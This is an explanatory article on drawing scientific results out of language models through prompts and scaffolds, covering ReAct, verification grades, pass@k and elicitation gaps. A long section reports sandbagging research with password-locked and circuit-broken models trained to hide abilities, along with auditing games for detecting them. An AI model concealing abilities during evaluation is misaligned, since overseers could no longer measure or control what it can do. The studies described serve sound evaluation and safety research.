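# Prompting and scaffolding as ways to draw scientific results out of AI models

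## Models, prompts, scaffolds and what counts as a verified result

Prompting and scaffolding are two ways to get better results from a trained AI model without training it again. Prompting means choosing the text that goes into the model. Scaffolding means writing a program around the model that gives it tools, feedback and further attempts. Researchers in chemistry, materials, biology, physics and mathematics apply both to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. The reported results range from laboratory syntheses to proofs of long-open conjectures. It is often hard to tell whether the model was already capable of producing such a result, or whether the result came mostly from the search program, the checker and the people guiding the model.

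### The model and the prompt

A language model is a mathematical function that continues text. As Liu (2026) describes it in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, a fixed program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that might come next. To write an answer, the computer draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again, sometimes thousands of times. The function contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which change during training but not during ordinary use. The underlying model is this function alone, with its weights fixed.

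A user can therefore improve the output only through the input, which is called the prompt. Besides a question, a prompt can contain instructions about method or format, worked examples, a table of measurements, passages from papers, a list of available tools, or the model's own last attempt with a score attached. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) built their prompts from a general system message, a description of the goal and of how to submit an answer, any data from earlier subtasks, formatting instructions and short descriptions of the tools. Iterative prompting means repeatedly pasting the last result back in and asking for a better one. When a program does this instead of a person, the program is already a simple scaffold.

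### The loop

A model only produces text, so it cannot open a database or start a simulation on its own. A scaffold lets it do so by treating some of the text as commands. Ríos-García and colleagues write the state of the system at step *t* as a pair (*P*, *hₜ*), where *P* is the task prompt and *hₜ* is the history so far. The scaffold joins the two into one input, and the model returns an action, which may be a line of reasoning, a request to run a tool or a final answer. If the action is a tool request, the scaffold runs the tool and appends the output, called an observation, to the history, which becomes *hₜ₊₁*. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or a stopping rule is met, usually a cap on the number of steps.

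Many sources call the scaffold a harness, a word that entered practice only recently, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026). Liu gives the popular definition, "agent = model + harness", under which the harness is everything outside the weights: tools, memory files, instructions, and the division of work among several copies of the model. For example, *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites the documentation for the coding product Claude Code, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. In an older sense, an evaluation harness is the program that feeds test questions to a system and marks the answers, and "the harness" in a paper may refer to that program.

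The standard simple loop is ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted a frozen Google model, PaLM-540B, with a handful of human-written examples in which thoughts, actions and observations alternate. For factual questions, the model's available actions were to search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on that page, or finish with an answer. Each thought was added to the text from which the model produced its next step, but had no effect on the outside world.

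On a test of checking claims against Wikipedia, ReAct got 60.9% right, against 56.3% for the same model reasoning step by step without tools. But on questions that require combining several articles, it did slightly worse, 27.4% against 29.4%. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures on those questions. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of ReAct's. Of ReAct's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action, and another 23% followed from searches that returned nothing useful. The best score on these questions, 35.1%, came from running ReAct first and, if it ran out of steps, taking a majority vote among answers generated without tools.

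Even for a scaffold as small as ReAct, how much the scaffold itself contributes is open to dispute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments on planning tasks, such as a text game set in a household, and attributes the performance to how closely the worked examples resembled the task, not to the interleaving of thought and action. If that is right, the prompt produced part of the effect that had been credited to the loop. ReAct is still used as a baseline. In 2026, Ríos-García and colleagues ran it alongside structured tool calling, a variant in which the model provider's software extracts the tool's name and arguments from the output, so the scaffold does not have to find them in running text.

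### One question, two setups

A hypothetical example, with real solvents but invented figures, shows the difference a loop can make. A chemist runs a reaction at 110 °C in dimethylformamide, with potassium carbonate as the base. Dimethylformamide is a common solvent, but it can harm fertility and unborn children, so the chemist would like a safer one.

In the plain setup, the chemist asks once. The model names Cyrene, a cellulose-derived liquid often suggested as a replacement for dimethylformamide, and adds a paragraph of sensible reasons. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single call like this as the limiting case of an agent, with one answer and no external action.

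Now the chemist puts the same model into a loop with a literature search and a program that estimates solubility. The prompt also requires a solvent that stays liquid at 110 °C, remains stable in the base, and dissolves at least 0.10 moles of starting material per litre. The model again begins with Cyrene, but this time it outputs a search query about Cyrene and potassium carbonate. The scaffold runs the search and gives the model a passage reporting that Cyrene reacts with bases on heating. The model then drops Cyrene and requests a solubility estimate for gamma-valerolactone. The estimate is 0.04 moles per litre, which is too low. The model tries N-butylpyrrolidone next, gets an estimate of 0.17, and submits that solvent as its answer.

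The second answer is better, although the same model weights produced both. The warning about bases came from the search tool, but the model might well have given it unaided if the chemist had asked. The chemist supplied the list of requirements, the simulator supplied the solubility figures, and the model supplied the candidates and the order in which to try them. Nobody has yet tested N-butylpyrrolidone in the lab for this purpose.

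### Grades of verification

Whatever decides whether a proposed result is right is the verifier, and verifiers differ a great deal in strength.

Expert judgement is the weakest common grade of verification. In *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner*, Stoughton describes a Carnegie Mellon University system that connected GPT-4 to web search, technical manuals and laboratory robots. In one test, the models wrote procedures for making aspirin, acetaminophen and ibuprofen, and the researchers scored the procedures partly on whether the steps would have produced the right substance. Only GPT-4 with search wrote an acceptable procedure for ibuprofen. The scores measured how convincing the procedures were to people who know chemistry. Experts can check mathematics more thoroughly because the whole argument is on the page, but review is slow and reviewers miss errors. AI reviewers can miss them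 too. Liu describes a number theory manuscript in which three leading AI systems found no error over twelve rounds of review, after which OSVerify, a checking agent that Liu presents as one of "our agents", found one.

Simulation is a better check, since persuasive text doesn't change the result of a calculation. In one of the test environments that Ríos-García and colleagues built, the software uses thermodynamic data to calculate which colours and precipitates appear when the agent adds a reagent to an unknown solution. However, any error in a simulation's physics affects its results, and the check usually allows a tolerance. Another of their tasks accepts a diffusion rate for particles in molten silica if it is within 20% of the target. In the solvent case, if an estimate of 0.17 were twice the true solubility, the true solubility would be below the requirement.

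An exact check allows no margin of error in the result. For some problems, a short program can accept or reject a candidate by counting, multiplying or comparing. For proofs, the usual tool is Lean, a programming language in which every step of an argument is written as code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small core program, the kernel, tests each step against basic logical axioms. It adds that people have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages because a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another.

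The largest test of this method so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in it on four grounds: the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, the code proves that statement and no other, and the proof passes several separate checkers.

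A checked proof can mislead when the statement it proves is not the paper's main theorem, and this mismatch is easy to overlook. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from one of its models, many with Lean code. Of 290 results with code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shared by the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved each paper's main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it.

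Claims about matter, such as that a liquid dissolves a salt, need a laboratory experiment because a proof checker cannot establish them. The Carnegie Mellon team's Coscientist designed a procedure for two well-known reactions and ran it on robots, and one of the researchers then found the expected spectral signatures in the samples. A single experiment can still go wrong through an impure reagent, a badly calibrated instrument or a misread spectrum. Independent replication, in which other people repeat the work with their own materials and equipment, guards against such errors. Replicating a formal proof takes little effort. Dozens of people rebuilt Alpöge's code within a day and obtained the same proof file, whereas a chemical result may take another laboratory weeks to replicate.

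These grades are an imperfect ranking. A theorem that several proof checkers have accepted is better verified than a compound that one laboratory has made once. A claim is best judged by whether it has reached the strongest grade possible in its subject.

### Correct, new and useful

Verification establishes only whether a result is correct. Whether it is new depends on what has already been published, and much of the confusion over AI discoveries comes from conflating the two questions. Most of the cautionary examples come from the more than one thousand problems left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* reports that the model had searched the internet and reproduced existing attempts at solutions that nobody had noticed. Liu adds the example of Erdős problem 397, which an AI system proved in early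 2026. The problem turned out to be a question from the 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team.

Harmonic said that its system Aristotle had proved Problem 124 in six hours, and the proof passed a proof checker. According to Spektrum, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects the problems, pointed out that there are two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. Terence Tao explained that it was easy because Erdős had left out a condition in two of three papers, and without that condition the statement follows from a known result. The proof was correct, and apparently nobody had written it down before, but it gave mathematicians little information about the question Erdős had meant to ask. The proof checker could not detect that the statement differed from the one he intended.

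Whether a result is useful is a separate question, and the answer depends on who will use it. A solvent that works may cost too much or be impossible to remove afterwards. In mathematics, much of a proof's use lies in what people learn from it, and Liu lists understanding as a stage of research distinct from verification. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

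In chemistry, a "new" result can be a new compound, a new reaction or better conditions for a known reaction. A new compound is a molecule that nobody has made or described before, and chemists make most new compounds by familiar methods. A new reaction is a kind of transformation that nobody had carried out, such as a way of joining two classes of molecule that previously would not join. Better conditions are a change of solvent, catalyst, temperature or quantities that raises the yield or lowers the cost. A new compound needs proof of its structure, while a new reaction should also work on more than one pair of starting materials. Improved conditions need a fair comparison with the old ones.

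Coscientist's laboratory test produced none of these. The Suzuki and Sonogashira reactions, which use palladium to join carbon atoms, date from the 1970s, and the system looked them up, largely on Wikipedia. The result was correct, and valuable as a demonstration that a model could run robotic equipment. Even if N-butylpyrrolidone doubled the yield in the invented example, the result would at best be a set of better reaction conditions.

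### Scores belong to setups

A test score can reflect the scaffold as well as the model. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same scaffold, with the same tools, marking and budget, the gap is evidence about the models under those conditions. If each ran in a scaffold tuned for it, the gap compares two complete systems. A poor result can likewise be due to the model or the setup. Liu reports that GPT-5.5 Pro, used through its web interface, gave a wrong proof for a problem about algebraic groups, while GPT-5.5 gave a correct one in 44 minutes inside Rethlas, a scaffold that alternates between writing a proof and refereeing it. This is one problem, reported by someone who works on such systems, and the two setups used slightly different versions of the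 model. By Liu's own account, a chat interface is also a harness, with web search and code execution built in. Still, anyone who had seen only the failed attempt might have concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-5.5, so it is safer to read a low score as a lower bound on what a model can do.

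## What it means for an ability to be latent, and how that can be tested

If a low score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, the model may be able to do more than anyone has seen it do. An ability is latent when the model's weights support it but ordinary use does not show it. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's measured score and the best score it could reach with the same weights and a better setup. Researchers can't measure this gap directly because nobody knows the best possible setup, so they estimate it from experiments in which they control part of the answer.

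*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt makes it do so, meaning a prompt that does not itself provide the capability. In the paper's example of translating single words from French to English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French-English dictionary is not.

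The dictionary is an easy case. Scientific prompts often contain a table of measurements, a relevant paper or a worked solution to a similar problem, and it is much less clear whether these provide the capability or only give the model material to use it on.

### Three sources of success

If a model fails a problem when asked once but solves it inside a scaffold, it may have been able to do the task all along and needed a better request. This may have been true of the warning about bases in the solvent example.

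Alternatively, the model may produce the right answer only rarely. If it names N-butylpyrrolidone once in 200 replies, a program can test every reply and discard the failures. The chemist then sees a correct answer that asking once would almost never have produced. The improvement comes from searching, which requires both generating the replies and checking them.

The setup may also supply information or skill that the weights lack, as the simulator did with its solubility figures. A retrieved paper, an expert's hint or a numerical solver can do the same.

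Most reported successes mix the three, and the mix affects what other people can expect when they try the method. A good question is easy to copy, but a search works only where someone has a verifier and the budget to run it many times. A result that depended on an expert's hint may need the expert again.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

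pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that has a 0.1% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt will usually seem unable to answer it if asked only once. But the chance of getting at least one correct answer in *k* attempts, called pass@k, is 63% for 1,000 attempts and 95% for about 3,000.

Repeated attempts help a user only if something can pick out the right one. If a model is right once in 1,000 attempts, and a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, then out of 100,000 attempts it accepts the 100 right answers and about 999 wrong ones. Only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. Running the search for longer does not change that share, and a scaffold that stops at the first accepted answer will be wrong about ten times in eleven. A second check that also accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, with errors unrelated to the first, leaves about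 ten wrong answers and raises the share to 91%.

Long tasks have a similar problem, because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps succeeds 80% of the time, they all succeed with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Suppose instead that a perfect check follows each step, and each step can be tried up to three times. A step then fails only if all three tries fail, which happens 0.8% of the time, so the whole task succeeds with probability 0.992¹⁰, or 92%. Each step needs only 1.24 tries on average. Three attempts at the whole task, with a check only at the end, would succeed just 29% of the time. The placement of the check therefore matters more than the number of retries. If the check after each step misses one in ten wrong steps, the 92% falls to about 74%.

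All these figures assume that attempts are independent, and in practice they often aren't. A model that misunderstands a reaction tends to misunderstand it every time. In the extreme case, the model can never do 20% of the steps and always gets the other 80% right. Retries then don't help, and the success rate on the ten-step task stays at 11%.

Benchmark averages hide the same difficulty. If every problem has a success rate of 0.1%, a thousand attempts at each will solve about 63% of the problems. If one problem in ten has a success rate of 1% and the rest have zero, the average is still 0.1%, but a thousand attempts at each will solve only about 10%.

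Verifiers' errors repeat too. A wrong answer that exploits a flaw in a verifier will pass every time, and two verifiers with the same flaw are little better than one. In iterative prompting and evolutionary search, which builds new attempts from high-scoring old ones, attempts are deliberately not independent. These methods can do better than the formula predicts when the feedback is informative, and worse when the feedback leads every later attempt to follow the same wrong approach.

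Pass@k cannot define latent ability without a limit on *k*. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that, with an astronomically large number of attempts, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would eventually spell out a correct solution. A 20-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take around 10⁹⁴ attempts. The claim that an ability is latent is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts and a stated way of recognising success.

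### Abilities hidden behind a password

To test an elicitation method properly, a researcher needs a model with a hidden ability of known size. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to have one. For programming, they trained a capable 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek to give good solutions when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate poor solutions written by a much smaller model, Pythia-1B. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the score without it shows the performance an ordinary user would see. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without using the password.

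The main method was fine-tuning, or further training on a small number of examples. For tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries so little information. On a task that involved explaining the mistake in a piece of code, models fine-tuned on reference explanations never scored as high as they did with the password. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama-7B, made the locked models better than Llama-7B but often left them far worse than they were with the password.

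One worked solution cannot teach a model to program, so if a model's score jumps after one, nearly all of the skill must already have been in its weights. This inference is weaker with more demonstrations, since several hundred good examples could teach the model something new.

Greenblatt and colleagues also list reasons why password-locked abilities may be easier to elicit than naturally latent ones. They trained the hidden behaviour deliberately, which may have made it unusually accessible. In a toy task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

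The 2024 experiments are weak evidence about prompting, because the team had made no special effort to make the locks resist it. *The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared prompting with other methods. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), the 2025 study found that both prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, though only fine-tuning worked on code generation. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal signals, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues also built a harder "circuit-broken" lock, in which extra training changes the model's internal representations whenever the password is missing.

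In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on both kinds of lock, using Mistral models. The table gives accuracy without the password, in per cent. "Base" is the model before it was trained to follow instructions, and "instruct" is the model after that training.

| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
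|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the opening words of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

On the plain password locks, changing the text worked much better than retraining, contrary to the usual expectation. The small number of demonstrations used in retraining may explain this, since Greenblatt and colleagues had needed many more for multiple-choice questions. The results in the table also don't support the idea that one prompt works reliably. Five worked examples did as well as any other method on the password-locked base model, but much worse than writing the opening words on the circuit-broken one. In another experiment,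 ordinary models were given a prompt to underperform on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Five worked examples raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, by 46 percentage points but lowered that of Mistral-24B by 9.

Le and colleagues got much better results from fine-tuning, which recovered 90% to 103% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores across eleven password-locked models. Their own method recovered 94% to 101% by setting a few internal signals to the values they take when the model answers properly. Adding noise to the weights recovered almost nothing.

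Elicitation can fail even when a model has the ability being tested. With the password, the circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built had an accuracy within 0.04 of the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without it, neither fine-tuning nor any internal edit they tried closed more than 19% of the accuracy gap. An evaluator who tried all these methods but never saw the password would have wrongly concluded that the ability was absent. Niyigaba and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning on their circuit-broken models, so the resistance may depend on how the ability was locked.

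Scoring can also overstate how much ability a method recovers. When Le and colleagues applied their method to the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter's team had released, it appeared to recover 89% of the gap, judged by which answer letter the model rated most likely. When the model had to write text, much of its output was incoherent, and coherent recovery was only 35% of the gap.

In all these studies the experimenters knew which models had hidden abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners in which the investigators didn't know. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. One team trained five models, some with password locks and others with harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, meant to mislead investigators. Another team had to find the locked ones. Using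 transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal signals, it classified one of the five models correctly. Once it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

A single correct demonstration restored full performance in every locked model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, which made it a poor detector. That side effect may be the more important finding about latent ability, since it suggests that models nobody has locked can also score below what their weights allow. The demonstration may just have shown them the expected form of answer. The game also required that the password contain no information about how to solve the task. That rule is worth copying in other tests, because without it a higher score with the password could have come from the password's content.

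### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Many recent reasoning models owe their skill in mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In 2025, Yue and colleagues argued that this mostly makes a model use its existing abilities more often rather than giving it new ones, and researchers have disputed the question since. On their view, training raises *p* on problems where *p* was already above zero.

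The study compared models before and after such training, using pass@k. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the untrained base models overtook them on every benchmark as *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at *k* = 128. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Training had narrowed the model's attempts to fewer approaches, which helped on most problems but left it unable to solve some that the base model could occasionally solve.

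Because a few hundred attempts could hit some numerical answers by luck, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Their programming results also suggest that luck is not the explanation, since passing a full set of tests by guessing is close to impossible.

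They also found that distillation, in which a small model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's. This may be because distillation brings in solutions from outside, while reinforcement learning can only reward solutions the model has already produced. Greenblatt and colleagues had seen the same dependence on the model's existing answers in their locked models. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden programming ability, where the models' visible answers were sometimes right, but worked less well in mathematics, where those answers were very poor.

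The evidence covers only models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained on a larger scale would overtake the base model. They used only two problems to test whether the base model was likely to generate the trained model's solutions. Pass@k is also a generous measure, because a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 72% chance of counting as able to solve it at *k* = 256.

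*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite about training on a curriculum, meaning problems in a planned order, usually from easier to harder. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts will almost certainly earn no reward, so the model learns nothing from it. Practice on easier problems might raise the rate to one in a thousand, which is often enough for the model to start earning rewards. The final skill was then latent in the base model if *k*, the number of attempts allowed, is a million, but it counts as new if *k* is a thousand. Part of the disagreement is therefore about where to set *k*, and experiments will not settle that part.

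For scientific work, making a right answer more frequent can matter as much as making it possible. With the earlier verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers, 9% of accepted answers are right when the model is right 0.1% of the time, but 98% are right when the model is right 30% of the time. If each check takes a week in the laboratory, only the second model is useful. A good prompt can produce a similar increase in the rate of right answers without changing the model's weights.

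### A reactor with invented chemistry

Password locks can test whether an elicitation method recovers something already in the weights, but not whether a model with tools can discover something that was never there. Discovery is difficult to test on real scientific problems, because the model may have seen the answer in a paper during training. *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing* (Werbrouck, Lindsay and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using invented chemistry.

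The experiment used a simulated reactor for growing very thin films by atomic layer deposition. In this process, an operator exposes a surface to two gases in turn, and each gas reacts only until it has used up the available sites, so every cycle adds a controlled amount of material. Gemini 2.5 Pro, running in a ReAct loop, had to work out how the system behaved. It could open valves, change temperatures and set the timing. It received pressure readings and the weight of the film, and a smaller model summarised each experiment. The prompt called the chemicals A and B and gave almost no information about them beyond a decomposition temperature.

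With fast reactions, the AI model discovered the self-limiting growth in all three runs. Werbrouck and colleagues then slowed one reaction and made chemical B less volatile. Seeing the full effect now required heating the supply of B from 300 to 550 kelvin and keeping its valve open for at least 40 seconds. Given 3,600 seconds of simulated reactor time, the model instead described a weak, slow form of growth in every run, and doubling the time did not change this result.

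Next they kept the longer time and added one sentence to the prompt, a rule of thumb that a single layer weighs between 10 and 50 nanograms per square centimetre. One of three runs now found the slow reaction and ran it to completion. Another raised the temperature until B decomposed and mistook the resulting growth for atomic layer deposition, and the third stayed with the weak growth. The hint provided a standard by which the weak growth looked too small, and so a reason to keep looking, without revealing the reaction or the settings that would expose it.

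This is a neat example of a setup supplying information, but it rests on only six runs. One of the three runs with the hint succeeded, and none of the three without it did. If the hint had no effect and one of the six runs was going to succeed anyway, there was a 50% chance that it would be a run with the hint. Thirty runs of each kind would be far more convincing.

The same team tested several models on a word game set in an alien market, where the model must work out which goods the aliens refuse to sell. They refuse any whose name contains *m* or *p*. GPT-5 did much better than the others at first, largely because it ran many more tests before answering. When the prompt required a fixed number of tests, results improved markedly. Much of the missing performance was recovered just by asking for more tests, since the instruction revealed nothing about the rule and only kept the models from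 answering too early.

How far persistence helps depends on the problem. About 32% of common English words contain *m* or *p*, so a player who tries random words can expect a refusal within about three tries. If the aliens had refused only words with *z*, which make up 1.3% of the list, 20 random words would all have been accepted 77% of the time, leaving the player with no clue. The starting word also mattered, because models very often began with "apple", and some concluded from it that the aliens object to a double *p*.

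Because the chemicals are fictional, a model cannot look up the answer, but some of what it remembers can still help. The simulator follows standard equations for gas flow and reaction rates, and a model trained on text about atomic layer deposition can use it to work out what kind of pattern to look for. A larger version used four chemicals with reactions based on those of hydrogen fluoride, water, trimethylaluminium and ethanol, but replaced their names with letters. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can apply general knowledge to unfamiliar cases, which much laboratory work also requires.

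### Does a rich enough setup contain the answer?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that the model deserves much credit for a discovery made inside an elaborate scaffold. With enough documents, tools, hints and feedback, the setup may already contain the answer, so that the model only has to copy it out. The dictionary in the French prompt is the clearest example, but a verifier can also reveal an answer. If a six-digit combination lock only opens or stays shut, a thief trying combinations in random order needs about 500,000 tries on average. If each wheel clicks at its correct digit, 60 tries are enough. A scoring program that rewards every small step towards a solution gives the same kind of help as the clicks, and almost any source of proposals will succeed with it.

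The objection fails, however, where feedback is sparse and right answers are rare. Suppose only one of 10³⁰ possible molecules is right, and a pass-or-fail test finds it among a model's first thousand proposals. A thousand random proposals would have had one chance in 10²⁷ of including it, so the model's choices, or the hints behind them, must have ruled out nearly all the wrong molecules. If one molecule in a thousand were right, a thousand random proposals would have included a right one 63% of the time, and the model may have contributed nothing. Researchers rarely know in advance how common right answers are, so they have to compare the model's proposals with random ones.

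That comparison replaces the model with a generator of random proposals and keeps the checker and the number of checks the same. The proposals should at least be valid, for instance molecules that could exist, since beating random strings of characters proves little. The elicitation studies used similar controls. When Le and colleagues edited a random internal direction instead of the one they had identified, the password-locked models recovered almost nothing. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to output random tokens unless it saw the password, and reinforcement learning could not recover the hidden ability because there were no good attempts to reward.

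Another check is to run the same setup with a weaker model. If the weaker model does as well, the result probably came mostly from the scaffold or the prompt. If it fails, the stronger model contributed something, though perhaps not scientific insight, because the weaker model may have formatted its tool calls incorrectly or, as in the alien market, stopped too soon. Reading the traces (the full records of reasoning, tool calls and observations) can reveal formatting errors, and giving both models the same number of experiments rules out early stopping. Experiments that insert one run's trace into another also test whether a model can finish the work from that run's progress.

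Removing the hints is the most direct test of what the prompt supplied, and the reactor study shows that even a small amount of text can matter. The person who writes the prompt often knows the answer, or at least which approaches have failed, and may reveal some of this without noticing. A careful test would replace the hint with an uninformative sentence of similar length, so that prompt length could not explain a change in the score.

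Even a full set of controls may not yield a single figure for how much the model contributed to a result. Suppose a weak model solves no problems without a hint and 5% with it, while a strong model solves 10% without the hint and 60% with it. Switching to the strong model adds 10 percentage points without the hint and 55 with it. The hint adds 5 points for the weak model and 50 for the strong one. Reporting all four scores is better than crediting a percentage to the model alone, because most of the success requires both the strong model and the hint.

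## Experiments that change only the prompt

In a prompt experiment, researchers keep the model, tools and budget fixed and change only the prompt. Any difference in the score then comes from the prompt or from chance. A prompt can affect the score through its tone, such as saying "please", or through the facts it supplies, such as a table of melting points, and the prompts that researchers compare often differ in both.

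### A hint in a search for new particles

Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Discovery*, tested a range of prompts on a search for an unknown particle, using data from the LHC Olympics, a public challenge named after the Large Hadron Collider. The agents received one file of 122,124 simulated collisions, 772 of which involved the new particle, and a second file of only ordinary collisions. They had to score how likely each collision in the first file was to come from new physics. One agent planned the work, another wrote the code and two more reviewed it.

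The main measure was the significance improvement characteristic, or SIC. If a cut on the scores keeps a fraction ε_S of the new-particle collisions and a fraction ε_B of the ordinary ones, then

SIC = ε_S / √ε_B.

A cut that keeps 40% of the signal and 1% of the background has a SIC of 0.4 / √0.01 = 4. Keeping every collision gives 1, so an agent that learns nothing still scores about 1. Before any cut, the signal in this file is 772 / √121,352, or about 2.2 standard deviations. Particle physicists usually want 5 before they claim a discovery, so a SIC of 2.3 would in principle be enough to get there. But the reported scores are inflated because they use the best possible cut, and the researchers could find it only by knowing which collisions contained the particle.

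The default prompt contained a description of the data, a remark that the data might contain hidden new physics, and a claim that the agent was the best physics AI and the last hope of finding it. One variant added one sentence, "Machine learning techniques seem to be necessary." Another contained an instruction to propose at least five approaches and pursue the most promising and unique one. The team ran each version 16 times with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

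The default prompt did worst, and asking for five ideas barely helped. Most agents given this request looked at the data and then chose the same method, an isolation forest, which flags points that are easy to separate from the rest. The machine-learning hint helped much more, raising the average SIC to 3.36. Combining it with the request for ideas produced a wider range of methods but a slightly lower average.

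GPT-4.1 could already write and train a classifier, so the hint probably drew out a latent ability. Unlike the rule of thumb in the reactor study, the hint contained no information about what the agent was looking for. But it reflected the researchers' knowledge of which methods tend to work, which someone facing a truly new problem might not have.

The size of the benefit is uncertain, because a few runs account for much of the average. GPT-4.1's best runs with the hint reached a SIC of about 10. If only one of the 16 did so, the other 15 averaged 2.9. If the scores within each group had a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two averages of 16 runs would have a standard error of 0.7, and a gap of less than about 1.4 could easily be chance. The averages also leave out runs that failed, usually because the agent formatted its score file wrongly, and 6 of the 16 runs with one of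 these prompts failed.

Changing the model also had a large effect. With the hint in place, GPT-4o averaged 1.28, o4-mini 1.78 and GPT-5 4.46. GPT-5 carried out a bump hunt, a standard scan across a range of masses for a local excess of collisions, in all 16 of its runs, while GPT-4.1 did so in two. In eight runs, GPT-5 also left the combined mass of the collision products out of the classifier's training data to avoid creating a false bump, which no other model did. With an older model, a physicist might have had to put both steps in the prompt. However, all the comparisons between prompts used GPT-4.1, so the hint may help GPT-5 less, or not at all.

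### Threats, flattery and good manners

Diefenbacher and colleagues also compared five wordings of the prompt that included the hint. Two were short and plain, one of them written by GPT-5. The third was the original, with its line about the last hope. The fourth told the agent that its insights exceeded those of the average Nobel laureate and, twice, that the survival of humanity depended on the task. The fifth placed the agent at CMS, one of the collider's experiments, and warned that the collider might shut down unless somebody found new physics soon. The three dramatic versions scored higher than the two plain ones, and the two with the most explicit threats needed the fewest calls to the model.

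The team concluded that storytelling and urgency help. But the five texts also differ in length, order and background detail, any of which could explain the difference in results. Every agent's system prompt, a standing set of instructions, also contained both the flattery and the threat to humanity, so no group worked without them. A proper test would add or remove only the threatening sentence.

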